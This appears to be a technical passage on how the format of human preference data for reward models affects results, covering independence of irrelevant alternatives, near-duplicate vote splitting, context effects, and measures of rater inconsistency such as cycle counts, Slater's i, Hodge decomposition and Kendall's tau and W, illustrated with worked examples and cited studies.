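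The 86.7% therefore counts preferences that the software derived from group judgments, not separate decisions by the participants. The error rate may also be low partly because the comparisons were easier. Two groups of similar clips can differ more obviously than two clips that an algorithm paired because the reward model's preference between them was uncertain. A person ranking eight clips also has to order the clips that are nearly equal. Videos of a hopping robot are also much quicker to take in than long answers, and "further to the right" is a clearer standard than "better".

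Simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that the results of group comparisons depend heavily on how the groups are chosen. They gave each method the same number of preferences on six control tasks and compared the final results on a normalized scale. Comparisons of groups selected by an algorithm averaged about 0, significantly worse than the 0.58 for ordinary pairs. When a simulated user picked groups that covered the whole range from bad to good behavior, the average was 0.92, but the advantage over pairs was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting people decide what to compare, which a rater given a fixed list of nine outputs cannot do.

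## How other outputs in the list change a judgment

A rater can read every output carefully and still judge a pair differently because of what else is on the list. Suppose she prefers a one-paragraph answer about washing wool to a one-page answer. If the list also includes a five-page answer, the one-page answer may seem like a sensible compromise, and she may rank it first. Fatigue adds random error, which pulls the split in preferences between two outputs toward 50–50, whereas the rest of the list can push the split either way and can even reverse which output the majority prefers.

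### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Plackett-Luce model rules this out by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. If S and T are any two lists that both contain A and B, the assumption is

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}$$

where P(A | S) is the chance that the rater picks A as the best output in S. When we divide A's chance by B's, the sum in the denominator of the Plackett-Luce formula cancels:

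$$\frac{e^{r(A)} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{r(j)}}{e^{r(B)} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{r(j)}} = e^{r(A) - r(B)}$$

The model applies the assumption at every rank, so the odds of choosing A over B are the same whether the rater is filling first place from nine outputs or seventh place from three. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) notes that no other probabilistic model of choice satisfies the assumption, so evidence against it also counts against the model.

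### How a near-duplicate splits the vote

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a consoling funeral poem, A, to a blunt one, B. The developer adds A′, a copy of A with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Raters who like the consoling poem don't care which version they get, so half of them pick A and half pick A′. Nobody has changed her mind about B, but the model predicts something else:

| | Picks A | Picks A′ | Picks B |
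|---|---|---|---|
| These raters | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Plackett-Luce, given the 60–40 split | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

Under the model, the copy of poem A should take votes from both A and B in proportion to their popularity, but it takes votes only from A. This leaves B with more votes than A, so a reward model trained on these first choices gives B the higher score.

The damage depends on what the developer collects. If the reward model fits each kind of data as well as it can, it predicts that A beats B at these rates:

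| Training data | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|
| A and B compared as a pair | 60% |
| Favorite of three | 43% |
| Favorite of three, split into pairs (the favorite beats each of the others) | 43% |
| Full ranking of three, Plackett-Luce | 67% |
| Full ranking of three, split into pairs | 60% |

A full ranking helps because a rater who puts A′, the copy of A, first also reports whether she prefers A to B. Splitting full rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, therefore recovers the correct figure for how often raters prefer A to B. This works only because the presence of A′ doesn't change how any rater orders A and B.

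### From split votes to a worse language model

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain how split votes could train a language model to produce outputs that most people like less. Their simulation has two kinds of output. The popular kind is preferred by 60% of raters and the other by 40%, and no rater cares which output of her preferred kind she gets. The model already writes the popular kind 80% of the time.

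Many lists contain several outputs of the popular kind, whose supporters split their votes, and only one of the less popular kind, whose supporters all vote for it. The reward model gives the less popular kind a higher score because its votes are concentrated on one output. Training then pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest. The language model learned to write the popular kind when simulated raters chose between two outputs, but it learned to write the less popular kind almost exclusively when they chose from larger lists.

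Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this happens whenever the share of raters who want the popular kind is below

$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

where ζ is the share of the language model's outputs that are of the popular kind and K, at least three, is the list size. F is the popular kind's average share of the lists that contain both kinds. With ζ at 80%, it is 66% for lists of four and 77% for lists of nine, so a 70% majority would prevail with four outputs but lose with nine. For pairs, F is always 50%, so any majority prevails. The incentive is perverse because a language model that mostly writes what people want has a higher ζ, which makes the failure more likely.

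Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, fails in the same way with three or more outputs but not with pairs. Two other algorithms, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), can fail even with pairs, because they use the probability of writing an output as its score. If 60% of raters prefer each popular output to each unpopular one, inclusive learning makes each popular output 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. With 10 popular outputs and 100 unpopular ones, the language model would write a popular one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that this failure would favor long answers, since there are more ways to phrase them.

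The researchers also trained real reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They used GPT-4 to simulate two kinds of rater, instructing it to prefer a concise answer in 30% of cases. It chose its own, more informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each training list contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. Because the researchers set the percentage of raters who preferred concise answers themselves, the experiment shows that a full-sized reward model can make this mistake, but not how often human choices would cause it.

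Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might give more robust results. In the poem example, this works if raters submit full rankings, but not if they only name a favorite.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicate outputs can affect a reward model even when it is trained on pairwise comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method of fitting Bradley-Terry scores ranks outputs by their average win rate against all the others. Adding a copy of one output therefore makes that output count twice in the average of every other output.

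Suppose 70% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, since B always beats C but usually loses to A. Now add a near-copy of C. A still wins 70%, but B's win rate rises to 77% because it beats both versions of C. The reward model now scores B above A, although 70% of raters still prefer A to B.

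Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to outputs that closely resemble others. In their case study, which used one prompt and AI annotators, near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted model's.

The way a near-duplicate splits the vote can also show which outputs appeal to the same people, which pairwise data may hide. Suppose every pair among A, A′ and B splits evenly. In a choice from all three, B would get half the votes if A and A′ appeal to the same people, but a third if people's tastes for the three are unrelated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, in a probit model where a person's liking for one output can be correlated with her liking for another, choices of the best of three can determine the correlations but pairwise comparisons can't. A developer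 benefits from this extra information only with a model that doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Attraction and compromise effects

In the poem example, every rater has a fixed order and only the pooled votes violate the model. Experiments on consumer choice suggest that the other options available can also change which of two things a person prefers.

The attraction effect occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 36% of people offered a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen took the pen. When another group could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% picked it, but the share taking the Cross pen rose to 46%. Plackett-Luce can't produce this result, because in that model a new option always reduces every existing option's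 share.

The compromise effect occurs when an option gains support because it has become the middle one. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When a different group could also choose a $470 model, 57% picked the $240 camera and the rest split about equally between the other two. The $240 camera was now chosen about 2.6 times as often as the $170 one.

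Researchers have had trouble reproducing the attraction effect with realistic options. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues found it when numbers such as a price and a quality rating described the options, but usually not when people saw pictures or tried the products. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported few reliable effects in about 90 attempts. Joel Huber and colleagues, who had first demonstrated the effect in 1982, replied that it requires people to notice that one option is clearly worse than another and to have no strong preference beforehand. These replications didn't test whether the compromise effect also weakens with realistic options.

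Raters have to read chatbot answers to discover which is better, so these answers resemble the realistic options more than the numerical ones, which is a reason to expect weak attraction effects. But two drafts that differ by a single factual error are easy to compare, and the draft with the error could make the other look good. Developers can't predict the direction of the effect from similarity alone, because a copy of equal quality takes votes from the original, while a slightly worse copy may win votes for it.

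### Evidence from chatbot answers

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the near-duplicate effect in PRISM, where people scored two to four chatbot answers on one screen. They treated the highest-scoring answer as the person's choice and tested whether a chatbot lost more votes when a closely related one was also on the screen. The effect was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1. When both appeared, the odds of choosing an unrelated chatbot over one of them rose by about half (a log-odds shift of 0.40, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.69). Different sizes of the same model and different models from the same company showed almost no shift. Related chatbots don't always give nearly identical answers, so the test may understate the effect of an actual paraphrase.

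Bakshi and colleagues also analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. These votes can test whether score differences add up as Bradley-Terry requires, though they can't show the effect of a third answer. The differences don't quite add up. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better one easier to spot. Another is that voters differ in what they value, and related models share many qualities. Correcting for the effect barely changed the overall ranking of models.

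AI judges allow a more controlled test. Bakshi and colleagues had four of them choose among three answers, and compared lists containing a near-relative of one answer with lists containing an unrelated answer of similar strength. With all 200 prompts pooled, the relative shifted the log-odds by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16), but the average shift within individual prompts was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). Part of the pooled effect may therefore arise because related models do well on the same prompts. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that adding or removing irrelevant alternatives significantly changes language models' preferences, but it too tested AI judges rather than people.

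### Rating one output or choosing between two

People who rate an output alone have no other outputs to compare it with, so their ratings may disagree with choices made between outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" allowed. They reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time.

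That figure counts a tie in only one format as a disagreement. The results for the 500 pairs that people judged break down as follows:

| Ratings compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

A rater might give two answers a 6 and still slightly prefer one when she sees them together, so many of the one-sided ties may not be contradictions. Bansal and colleagues gave one-sided ties half credit when they measured how often a person's choice matched the majority choice of three others, and got 62.7%. By the same rule, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. The two formats therefore differ about as much as people using one format differ from each other.

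In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), the same 33 students rated answers and chose between pairs of them, doing the two tasks at different times. The answers were for 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset. A student's ratings and choices gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time. Two different students choosing between the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices were better data than ratings. The students didn't repeat either task, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from the format and how much from random error.

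Tripathi and colleagues found that AI judges' preferences depend heavily on whether they compare two answers or score each one separately. When the researchers made the answer a judge had liked less more assertive, wordier or more flattering, about 35% of pairwise choices reversed, compared with only 9% of preferences inferred from separate scores. Seeing two answers together may draw attention to differences in style. But separate scores may also be stable because they miss small differences. On pairs of equal quality from another dataset, separate scores tied at least 85% of the time and pairwise choices at most 7%.

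### Testing whether the list changes the order of a pair

To test for these effects directly, a developer can place the same two outputs in several lists, assign each rater to one list at random, and shuffle the positions. For lists S and T, the quantity to compare is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a_S}{b_S} - \ln\frac{a_T}{b_T}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a_S} + \frac{1}{b_S} + \frac{1}{a_T} + \frac{1}{b_T}}$$

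where a is the number of raters who rank A above B, b is the number who rank B above A, and SE is the standard error. Under Plackett-Luce, δ should be zero apart from sampling error. Suppose 240 of 400 raters prefer A when they see only the pair, but 200 of another 400 rank it above B in a list of nine. Then δ is 0.41, with a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.69, so the longer list probably made a difference.

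This alone doesn't show why, because fatigue would also move a 60–40 split toward 50–50. The developer needs a second list of nine that keeps A and B but replaces the other seven outputs with new ones of similar length. If the two long lists give the same split, fatigue or list size is the more likely explanation. If the splits differ, the other outputs are affecting the judgment. Useful lists to compare would be one with a paraphrase of A, one with a slightly worse version of A, or one with an output that makes A the middle option.

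A developer who records only raters' favorites should count first choices instead of how often A ranks above B. In the poem example, adding the copy of A leaves the share of raters who rank A above B at 60%, but lowers the ratio of first choices for A to first choices for B from 1.5 to 0.75.

Small effects take many judgments to detect. If judges split evenly between two outputs in one list, a developer needs about 390 judgments per list for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 in the log-odds between lists, and about 6,300 per list for a shift of 0.1.

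Testing the assumption on every possible list is impractical. Nine outputs can form 502 lists of two or more, 20 outputs can form more than a million, and the assumption could fail in only one of them. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices needed to test every list reliably grows at least exponentially with the number of outputs, roughly doubling for every two outputs added. For a test restricted to pairs, their lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. They also review simulations in which the standard statistical tests often rejected the assumption when it was true and failed to reject it when it was false. A developer will learn more from a few lists chosen to expose a particular effect, with enough raters for each, than from a few judgments on every list in a dataset.

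## Measuring inconsistency in comparisons and rankings

Testing whether a list changes the order of a pair takes many raters, each of whom sees one list. Measuring one rater's consistency takes several answers from the same person, and the kind of answers determines what a developer can learn:

| Answers from one rater | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, each on its own screen | How many cycles her preferences contain | Whether she would answer the same way again |
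| Some of the pairs | Cycles in groups of three where she judged all three pairs | Cycles that involve a skipped pair |
| Several rankings of the same outputs | Whether her order is stable | Cycles |
| A ranking, then separate questions about some of its pairs | Whether the ranking matches her pairwise choices | Why they differ, without further questions |

The only way to check whether a long ranking matches the preferences a rater would express about two outputs at a time is to have her rank the outputs and then judge pairs of them separately. Repeating the ranking can't show this, because a rater who skims the middle of the list the same way each time may produce the same ranking and look reliable. Collecting only pairwise judgments leaves no ranking to compare them with.

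Other checks need different data, so a developer has to plan them before collecting it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in separate sessions to find answers that don't reflect an opinion, rewording items to find preferences that depend on wording, and randomizing the presentation order to find raters who make little effort.

### Counting three-way cycles

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, measured a judge's consistency by counting three-way cycles. The number of wins for each output is enough to do this. Take any three outputs. If they don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats both of the others. If they do form a cycle, each beats one of the others and none beats both. The number of triples without a cycle is therefore the number of times that some output beats both of the others in its triple. An output with s wins does this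 once for every two outputs it beat, or s(s−1)/2 times. Subtracting these triples from the total leaves the number of cycles, d:

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

where n is the number of outputs and sᵢ is the number of wins for output i. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, derives the formula in this way.

The coefficient of consistence, ζ, compares d with the largest number of cycles that n outputs can produce:

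$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \begin{cases} (n^3 - n)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ (n^3 - 4n)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

A rater with no cycles scores 1, and a rater with as many as possible scores 0.

Five outputs form 10 triples, of which at most 5 can be cycles. Suppose a rater's choices give the outputs 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. The output with four wins beats both others in 6 triples, and each output with two wins does so in 1. Those 9 triples have no cycle, so d is 1 and the coefficient is 0.8. The best output beat everything and the worst lost to everything, so the cycle must be among the other three. Suppose a second rater's choices give 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 wins. Then 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 triples have no cycle, so d is 4 and the coefficient is 0.2. A rater who flipped a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 cycles on average, for an average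 coefficient of 0.5.

Some mistakes affect the number of cycles much more than others. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, D, E and she gets one pair wrong. If the pair is A and B, her answers fit the order B, A, C, D, E, with no cycle. If it is A and C, there is one cycle, through B. If it is A and E, there are three, one through each output in between, and the coefficient falls to 0.4. A rater with a perfect coefficient could therefore still have mixed up neighboring outputs.

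### Why short lists are a weak test

A rater who answers at random can avoid cycles by luck. There are n! ways to order n outputs and 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 ways to answer all the pairs, so the chance that random answers contain no cycle is the first number divided by the second:

| Outputs | Pairs to judge | Most cycles possible | Average with random answers | Chance of no cycle with random answers |
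|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 8.75 | 0.24% |

With four outputs, a rater who flips coins is as likely to get a perfect coefficient of 1 as the worst possible coefficient of 0. A developer can make the test stricter by combining several prompts. A coin flipper would complete five lists of four without a cycle only 0.7% of the time, but that test takes 30 comparisons. A single list of seven is stricter and takes only 21.

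These figures concern pure guessing, which is easy to detect compared with subtler problems. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds in simulations that a test based on cycle counts has limited power to detect preferences that don't fit a single set of scores, because it considers only three outputs at a time. When there are many outputs, a developer can still put a confidence interval on the coefficient, using a method from *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026).

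### Comparing lists of different lengths

The coefficient falls as lists get longer even if the share of triples that form cycles stays the same. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show this by rewriting it as

$$\zeta = 1 - r\,\frac{\binom{n}{3}}{d_{\max}}$$

where r is the share of triples that form cycles. The fraction is 1 for three outputs, 2 for four or five, and 2.8 for nine, and it approaches 4 as the list grows. If 10% of a rater's triples are cycles, her coefficient is 0.90 with three outputs, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with nine. A developer who wants to know whether longer lists contain more inconsistent preferences should therefore compare r.

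Whether r changes depends on which outputs the developer adds. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a Bradley-Terry judge and found that r fell as the list grew. When they had three small AI models compare homeless households or emergency patients by urgency, r stayed about constant. Their method made this second result almost inevitable, although they treat it as a difference between real data and the Bradley-Terry model. They drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cycles as the whole. In the simulation, every added item widened the range of quality, so more triples contained items that were easy to tell apart. Adding outputs sampled from the same chatbot should therefore leave r about the same if the rater judges each pair on its own, while adding much better and much worse outputs should lower it.

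The same formula lets a developer estimate the coefficient from only some of the pairs. If the developer chooses pairs at random, the share of complete triples (those where the rater judged all three pairs) that are cycles is an unbiased estimate of r. Suppose a rater judges a random half of the 36 pairs among nine outputs. On average, one triple in eight is complete, or about 10 of the 84. If one of 10 complete triples is a cycle, the estimated coefficient is 1 − 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.72.

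Selecting pairs at random is an inefficient way to find cycles, though. Judging all 15 pairs among six of the nine outputs gives 20 complete triples, while judging 18 random pairs gives about 10.

### The fewest reversals that remove every cycle

Another measure is the smallest number of answers that a developer would have to reverse to remove all the cycles. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) calls this number Slater's i, after the 1961 paper that introduced it. It is the smallest number of mistakes that could explain the answers if the rater has a consistent order. She may have made more, since mixing up two outputs that are next to each other in her order can happen without creating a cycle.

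The rater who got only the A–E comparison wrong has three cycles, but reversing that one answer removes them all. If she also gets B–D wrong, the outputs have 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 wins, as in the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.2, and reversing two answers removes all four cycles. Reporting both the number of cycles and the number of reversals needed to remove them helps distinguish a few surprising judgments from widespread confusion.

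The calculation can become impractical for long lists. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, notes that even deciding which output should come first under the Slater rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. This hardly matters for the lists that raters see, because a computer can quickly check all 362,880 possible orders of nine outputs.

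A more practical difficulty is that several orders can require the same number of reversals. Suppose a rater judges each pair among three outputs five times. She picks B over A by 3–2, A over C by 4–1, and C over B by 5–0. Her usual choices form a cycle, and each of the orders ACB, CBA and BAC (best first) contradicts just one of them. Aazami and Bray (2025) use an election with the same margins of 1, 3 and 5 to compare voting rules in *p-Orderings*. The Kemeny rule selects the order with the smallest total of contradicted margins, which here is ACB because it overrides only the 3–2 result.

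Maas and colleagues also give priority to the choices a rater makes most consistently. If she picks the output she really prefers 70% of the time, five identical answers are 69 times as likely to be right as wrong. Their method never reverses a unanimous choice. If unanimous choices form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data or the assumption of transitivity. They see the ability to detect such cycles as an advantage of pairwise choices over direct ranking.

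### Splitting preferences into a rankable part and a cyclic part

A count of cycles gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, propose a measure that uses the strength of each preference. Let Yᵢⱼ be how strongly a rater prefers output i to output j, with a negative number if she prefers j. The Hodge decomposition splits it into two parts:

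$$Y_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

The difference in scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, is the rankable part, and cᵢⱼ is the cyclic part. The method chooses the scores that minimize the sum of the squared cyclic parts. When the rater has judged every pair, each output's score is the sum of its Y values against the others, divided by n.

Suppose a rater prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2 points, and A to C by only 1 point. A's score is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is (−2 + 2)/3 = 0, and C's is (−1 − 2)/3 = −1. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives:

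| Comparison | Rater's answer | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The rankable parts sum to zero around a loop, because the loop returns to the score where it began, and whatever remains is cyclic. The squares of the answers add up to 9, of which the rankable part accounts for 6 and the cyclic part for 3, so the answers are one-third cyclic. Yet the rater's preferences are transitive, because she prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. A cyclic part shows that the strengths of the preferences don't add up, but it produces a cycle only when it is large enough. Singh and Davidov (2026) emphasize this distinction in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. If the rater had instead preferred C to A by 1 point, the answers would be 93% cyclic and would form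 a cycle.

The cyclic share depends on how the developer measures strength. Suppose the rater reports only which output is better, and the developer records 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Then even a perfect order of A, B, C has a cyclic part, because A's lead over C counts the same as its lead over B. The cyclic share is 11% for a perfect order of three outputs and 26% for one of nine. The cycle count is a better measure for such data.

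For repeated or pooled choices, a natural measure of preference strength is the log-odds of choosing one output over the other. With this measure, the cyclic part is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model fits. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 1.1, so the sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the cyclic part is 0.3 on each pair.

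When some pairs are missing, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part again, into a piece that comes from loops of three and a harmonic part that comes from longer loops that complete triples don't explain. If six answers are arranged in a circle and a rater compares each only with its two neighbors, there are no complete triples, so any inconsistency is harmonic. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency comes from loops of three, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items is unreliable but the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th can still be trusted.

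*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the same split into reward models by adding a cyclic term to the usual difference between two scores. With one small language model as the base, this improved results on a reward-model benchmark by 1.23%. The extra term also gives the model more freedom to fit other patterns, so the gain doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

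### Kendall's tau and W

To compare two rankings of the same outputs, a researcher can count the pairs that they order the same way (C) and the pairs that they order in opposite ways (D). Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five of six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The share of pairs on which two strict rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2. When a developer splits rankings into pairs for training, a tau of 0.6 between two rankings means that using the second instead of the first would change 20% of the pairs.

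For more than two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance. They add up the ranks that each output received, with 1 for first place, 2 for second and so on. If the rankings agree, these totals are far apart, and if the rankings are unrelated, the totals tend to be close together. For m rankings without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

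where Rᵢ is the total for output i and R̄ is the average total. Suppose a rater orders the same four outputs three times, as A, B, C, D, then B, A, C, D, then A, C, B, D. The totals are 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 12 for D, with an average of 7.5. The squared differences from the average add up to 35, and W is 12 × 35 / (9 × 60) = 0.78.

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m for m random rankings, which is 0.5 for two rankings and 0.2 for five. A W of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for two rankings, but shows a fair amount of stability for five.

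A rater can do well on stability and badly on transitivity, or the reverse. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A makes perfectly stable pairwise choices, but they form a cycle. A rater who makes up a new order each time never produces a cycle within a ranking, but she agrees with herself only by chance. Of the three AI judges in the study by Pokharel and colleagues, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most stable rankings on all four but had the most cycles on three of them.

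### An AI judge that ranked the same responses five times

*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) tested how stable rankings were when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 ranked seven chatbot responses to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, with ties allowed. It ranked each set five times, and the runs differed only in the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them. All five rankings put the same response first in only 8.4% of cases and the same response last in 20.2%.

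These rates are low but far above chance. A judge that chose at random among seven responses would pick the same one five times in a row in 0.04% of cases. A judge that picked its usual favorite 61% of the time would pick it all five times in about 8.4% of cases, and one that picked its usual least favorite 73% of the time would do so in about 20%. Devine also describes the 8.4% as a share "of all top responses". If that counts every response that came first at least once, the share of prompts with a unanimous winner would be higher.

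The instability doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was a poor judge. Devine points out that if the answers to a question about the capital of France are Paris, Lyon and Delhi, most people could pick the best and the worst, but if all three say Paris in different words, even people may struggle to agree. Some of the variation may also be position bias, since the order of the responses changed.

Devine then calculated W for each prompt and trained a language model on only the most consistently ranked half of the data. Another AI judge rated this model as good as or better than one trained on all the data in five of six languages. The filter may have helped by removing unreliable rankings or by keeping prompts whose best and worst responses differed most in quality. Filtering people by consistency, rather than prompts, could have larger side effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the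 least consistent people from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This kind of filtering may remove people with different values as well as noise.

### Rechecking a ranking with pairs

A developer can check whether a long ranking matches a rater's pairwise choices by having the rater rank nine outputs, then later showing her some of the pairs on separate screens. The developer should mix these pairs with other prompts and randomize which output appears on the left. If the rater remembers her ranking and repeats it, the check will make the ranking look better than it is.

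*TrustJudge* (2025) defines a similar measure for AI judges that both score responses and compare them in pairs. Its conflict ratio is the share of pairs where the scores and the comparison give different results, including cases where only one of them gives a tie. A developer could use positions in a ranking instead of scores, but should report reversals separately from one-sided ties, because a forced ranking can't contain ties.

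Some mismatches between rankings and pairwise choices will occur even if ranking works perfectly, because people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people choosing between financial gambles they valued almost equally made the same choice again 70.8% of the time. So if 70% of a rater's pairwise choices match her ranking, the ranking may be no less reliable than the choices.

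A developer can measure this baseline by asking about each pair twice. Suppose a rater's two answers to a pair match 82% of the time, but her ranking matches her answers only 74% of the time. If her errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, a pairwise answer reports her usual preference with probability a, where

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.82$$

This gives a = 0.9. The probability b that the ranking reports it follows from

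$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.74$$

which gives b = 0.8. The ranking therefore gets twice as many pairs wrong as the separate questions do. Without the repeated questions, the developer might have blamed the ranking for the whole 26% mismatch. It takes about 420 comparisons of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing 82% from 74%, so the developer would need to combine many lists.

The mismatch rate also depends on which pairs the developer rechecks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most inconsistency in AI judges comes from pairs of similar quality, where even a well-calibrated judge will often change its answer. Rechecking only neighbors in the ranking will make any rater look inconsistent, while rechecking only the best output against the worst will make almost any rater look consistent. It is more useful to report the mismatch rate by how far apart the outputs were in the ranking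 and whether they came from the top, middle or bottom. A higher rate among middle outputs than among equally close pairs at the top would suggest that the rater skimmed the middle.

The recheck alone doesn't show that the length of the list caused the mismatch, because a ranking screen also differs from a pairwise screen in other ways. To test whether length matters, the developer has to recheck short lists too and see whether the gap between a and b grows with the number of outputs.

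When outputs are quick to take in, a developer can ask raters to compare every pair instead of a sample. In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, participants saw all 66 possible pairs of 12 products seven times each and chose one product each time, making 462 choices per person. On average, they changed their choice more than twice on only 9.4% of the pairs. Few raters would read 462 pairs of long chatbot answers as carefully.

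### Reporting ties, abstentions and unfinished rankings

The formula for d assumes that every comparison has a winner. Kułakowski extends the coefficient to ties by counting two other kinds of inconsistent triple along with the ordinary cycle. In one, the rater ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. In the other, the rater ties A with B but prefers B to C and C to A. Without ties, four outputs can contain at most two cycles. With ties, all four of their triples can be inconsistent, so that maximum no longer applies.

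A developer should report the three kinds separately, because they can have different causes. A rater who can't notice small differences will naturally tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a finding that ties are involved in 85–90% of AI judges' transitivity violations. A judge that answered at random would produce about the same figure, because 14 of the 27 ways to answer three pairs with a win, a loss or a tie are inconsistent, and 12 of those 14 (86%) include a tie. The finding therefore doesn't show that ties are a special problem.

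Ties also affect the other measures. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) extends Slater's rule to comparisons with ties. For rankings, the usual adjustment to Kendall's tau is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. If one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other ties B with C but is otherwise the same, ordinary tau is 0.83 and τ_b is 0.91.

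An average tie rate can hide large differences between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts comparing items for aesthetic quality had tie rates from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared ties more often agreed less with the group. Developers should therefore report each rater's tie rate alongside their cycle rate.

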